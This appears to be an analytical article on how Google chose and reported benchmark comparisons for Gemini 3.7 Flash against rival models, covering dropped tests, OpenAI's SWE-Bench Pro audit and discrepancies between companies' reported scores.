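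Gemini 3.7 Flash has the highest score on 8 of the 13 benchmarks Google added, counting OSWorld-2.0, but on only one of the five it kept. This is consistent with Google choosing benchmarks that favour the model, but it could also be chance. A random pick of five of the 18 benchmarks would include at most one of the model's nine first places about one time in seven. Google also added tests on which the model scored low, such as Terminal-Bench 3.0, where it got 14.9%.

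OSWorld-Verified was probably dropped because it was becoming too easy, not to hide a weak result, since 3.6 Flash had the highest score on it in July. 3.6 Flash scored 83.0% on that test and 33.8% on OSWorld-2.0, which leaves far more room to show progress. It is harder to tell whether MLE-Bench was left out selectively, because 3.6 Flash was second there, 3.0 points behind Sonnet 5, and the August documents give no score for 3.7 Flash.

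SWE-Bench Pro is the most suspicious omission. Gemini 3.7 Flash later scored 60.4% on it, below Sonnet 5's 63.2% and the 63.4% that OpenAI reports for Terra. But there was also a good reason to drop it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

OpenAI's audit began with an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then examined each flagged task in its original project, and a researcher reviewed their findings. This process identified 200 broken tasks. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. Some tests rejected working code because they required details that the instructions never mentioned, while others checked too little and accepted incomplete code.

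OpenAI had its own motive for publishing the audit, though that doesn't make the audit wrong. Willison, a software developer who writes a blog about AI, pointed out that it appeared the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, whose best model scored 64.6% on SWE-Bench Pro while Claude Fable 5 scored 80%. A company has more reason to look for faults in a test when a competitor's model scores higher on it.

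The audit also doesn't fully explain why Google dropped SWE-Bench Pro when it did. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the audit to 8 July, but Google still used SWE-Bench Pro in the 3.6 Flash card on 21 July. Including SWE-Bench Pro would barely change the tally, with 3.7 Flash leading Sonnet 5 in 16 of 20 rows and Terra in 10 of 20.

Google also removed a row about its own models. The July table included the long-input test at 1 million tokens, the maximum that Flash accepts, where 3.6 Flash scored 54.0%. The August table stops at 128,000 tokens, where 3.7 Flash scored 97.0%. That score is weak evidence of how well 3.7 Flash handles an input eight times as long.

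### Who measured the competitors

In May, Google explained how it had compared 3.5 Flash with other companies' models. It took those companies' scores from their own reports unless it said otherwise, and by default used each model's maximum reasoning setting. Some scores came from public leaderboards. For a few tests, including the long-input test, Google ran the competitors itself.

The August scores are consistent with the same approach. Terra's scores on DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 2.1, OSWorld-2.0 and GDP.pdf match those in OpenAI's launch post to the decimal. Sonnet 5's 80.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is Anthropic's own figure, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 has a section on OSWorld-Verified but none on OSWorld-2.0, which is probably why Google left that cell blank.

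OpenAI's post has no scores for LVBench, CharXiv, HLE-Verified or the two biology tests, so Google probably ran Terra on those. Grouping Terra's 19 rows by their most likely source gives an interesting result:

| Probable source of Terra's score | Rows | 3.7 Flash ahead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 1 |
| Outside testers, such as Artificial Analysis, Arena and Zapier | 7 | 4 |
| Google, or unclear | 8 | 5 |

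Terra does best on the tests where OpenAI supplied the score. Each company may get better results from its own model because it knows which settings and instructions work well. The pattern could also come from what the tests cover, since Google's group includes long videos and long inputs, which Gemini models are good at, and OpenAI's group is mostly agent work. There are too few rows to separate the two explanations.

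OpenAI and Google report different Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI lists it at 70.7%, while Google's July card lists it at 73.8%. That 3.1-point difference is nearly twice GPT-5.6 Terra's lead over Gemini 3.7 Flash on the same test.

Four of Terra's scores differ between OpenAI's post and Google's table. OpenAI gives an Intelligence Index score of 55, and Google gives 57. Artificial Analysis' score for 3.6 Flash also rose by two points between July and August, so it had probably revised the index or repeated its runs. The GDPval-AA rating is 1593 in OpenAI's post and 1578 in Google's table, a normal difference because the rating changes as new models are added. On AutomationBench, OpenAI gives Terra 15.2% and Google gives it 23.6%. The tests may have used different tasks or reasoning settings, but Google's choice was generous to Terra, since 3.7 Flash would have led by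 15.2 points instead of 6.8 with OpenAI's figure.

OpenAI and Google disagree most on Agent's Last Exam, where OpenAI reports 50.4% for Terra and Google reports 28.0%. They almost certainly used different scoring rules, since OpenAI lists an older Gemini model at 32.1%, more than the 26.3% Google reports for 3.7 Flash. Google labels its figures "Pass rate", while OpenAI's may include partial credit.

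Sonnet 5's score on the long-input test also rose by 9.9 points between Google's July and August tables, which cut 3.7 Flash's lead from 25.4 points to 15.5. Google ran this test itself for every model in May and probably did so again, so the most likely causes are a higher reasoning setting or a corrected fault in the July run. The change shows that a company's first run of a competitor's model can be off by about 10 points, which is a reason for caution about Sonnet 5's 31.0% on HLE-Verified, where 3.7 Flash has its largest percentage-point lead over it. Anthropic reported 57.4% for Sonnet 5 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. The two tests differ, but the gap is large enough that the setup matters.

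The reasoning settings favour high scores over typical use. On the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis ran Terra at "max", Muse Spark 1.2 at "xhigh" and 3.7 Flash at "high". At its default level, 3.7 Flash scores 53, which is below the figures Google lists for all three competitors.

### The models that replaced them

Gemini 3.8 Flash followed three weeks later, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) lists it as based on 3.7 Flash. It beat both Terra and Sonnet 5 in 13 of 14 rows, losing to Terra only on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and to Sonnet 5 only on GDPval-AA. These counts come from the September table that Zeeb reproduces, supplemented with August scores where Zeeb leaves a competitor out.

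Google changed the comparison again for that release, dropping Muse Spark and the Agent's Last Exam benchmark and adding two much more expensive models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also raised 3.7 Flash's score on OSWorld-2.0 from 47.9% to 50.6%, just above Terra's 50.2%. With that score, 3.7 Flash would have led Terra in 11 of the 19 August rows instead of 10.

The September table also gives the share of legal tasks on which each model met every criterion, a much stricter measure than the one Google used in August. 3.7 Flash scored 8.8%, Sonnet 5 scored 5.0% and Terra scored 0.8%. On Vals AI's test of financial analysis, absent from the August table, 3.7 Flash scored 59.0%, about 5 points more than either competitor. Both results strengthen the case for using 3.7 Flash in professional work that starts from documents.

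All of these models now have stronger successors. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 9.4 points higher than Sonnet 5 on FrontierCode. OpenAI's closest equivalent to Terra is probably GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of two models it released in November. Artificial Analysis found that the two November models made up most of the frontier for cost per task, meaning that at most budgets no other model scored higher for the same money. Meta's Muse Wonder Full led DeepSWE in October, though it may belong to a higher tier than Muse Spark.

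Google's replacement, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, scored 57% on Terminal-Bench 4.1. None of the August models has a published score on 4.1, but 3.8 Flash scored almost the same on 4.0 and 4.1 (19.1% and 18.2%), so the two versions are probably about equally hard. Terra scored 23.6% on 4.0, the best of the August models but less than half of Hydrogen's score on 4.1.
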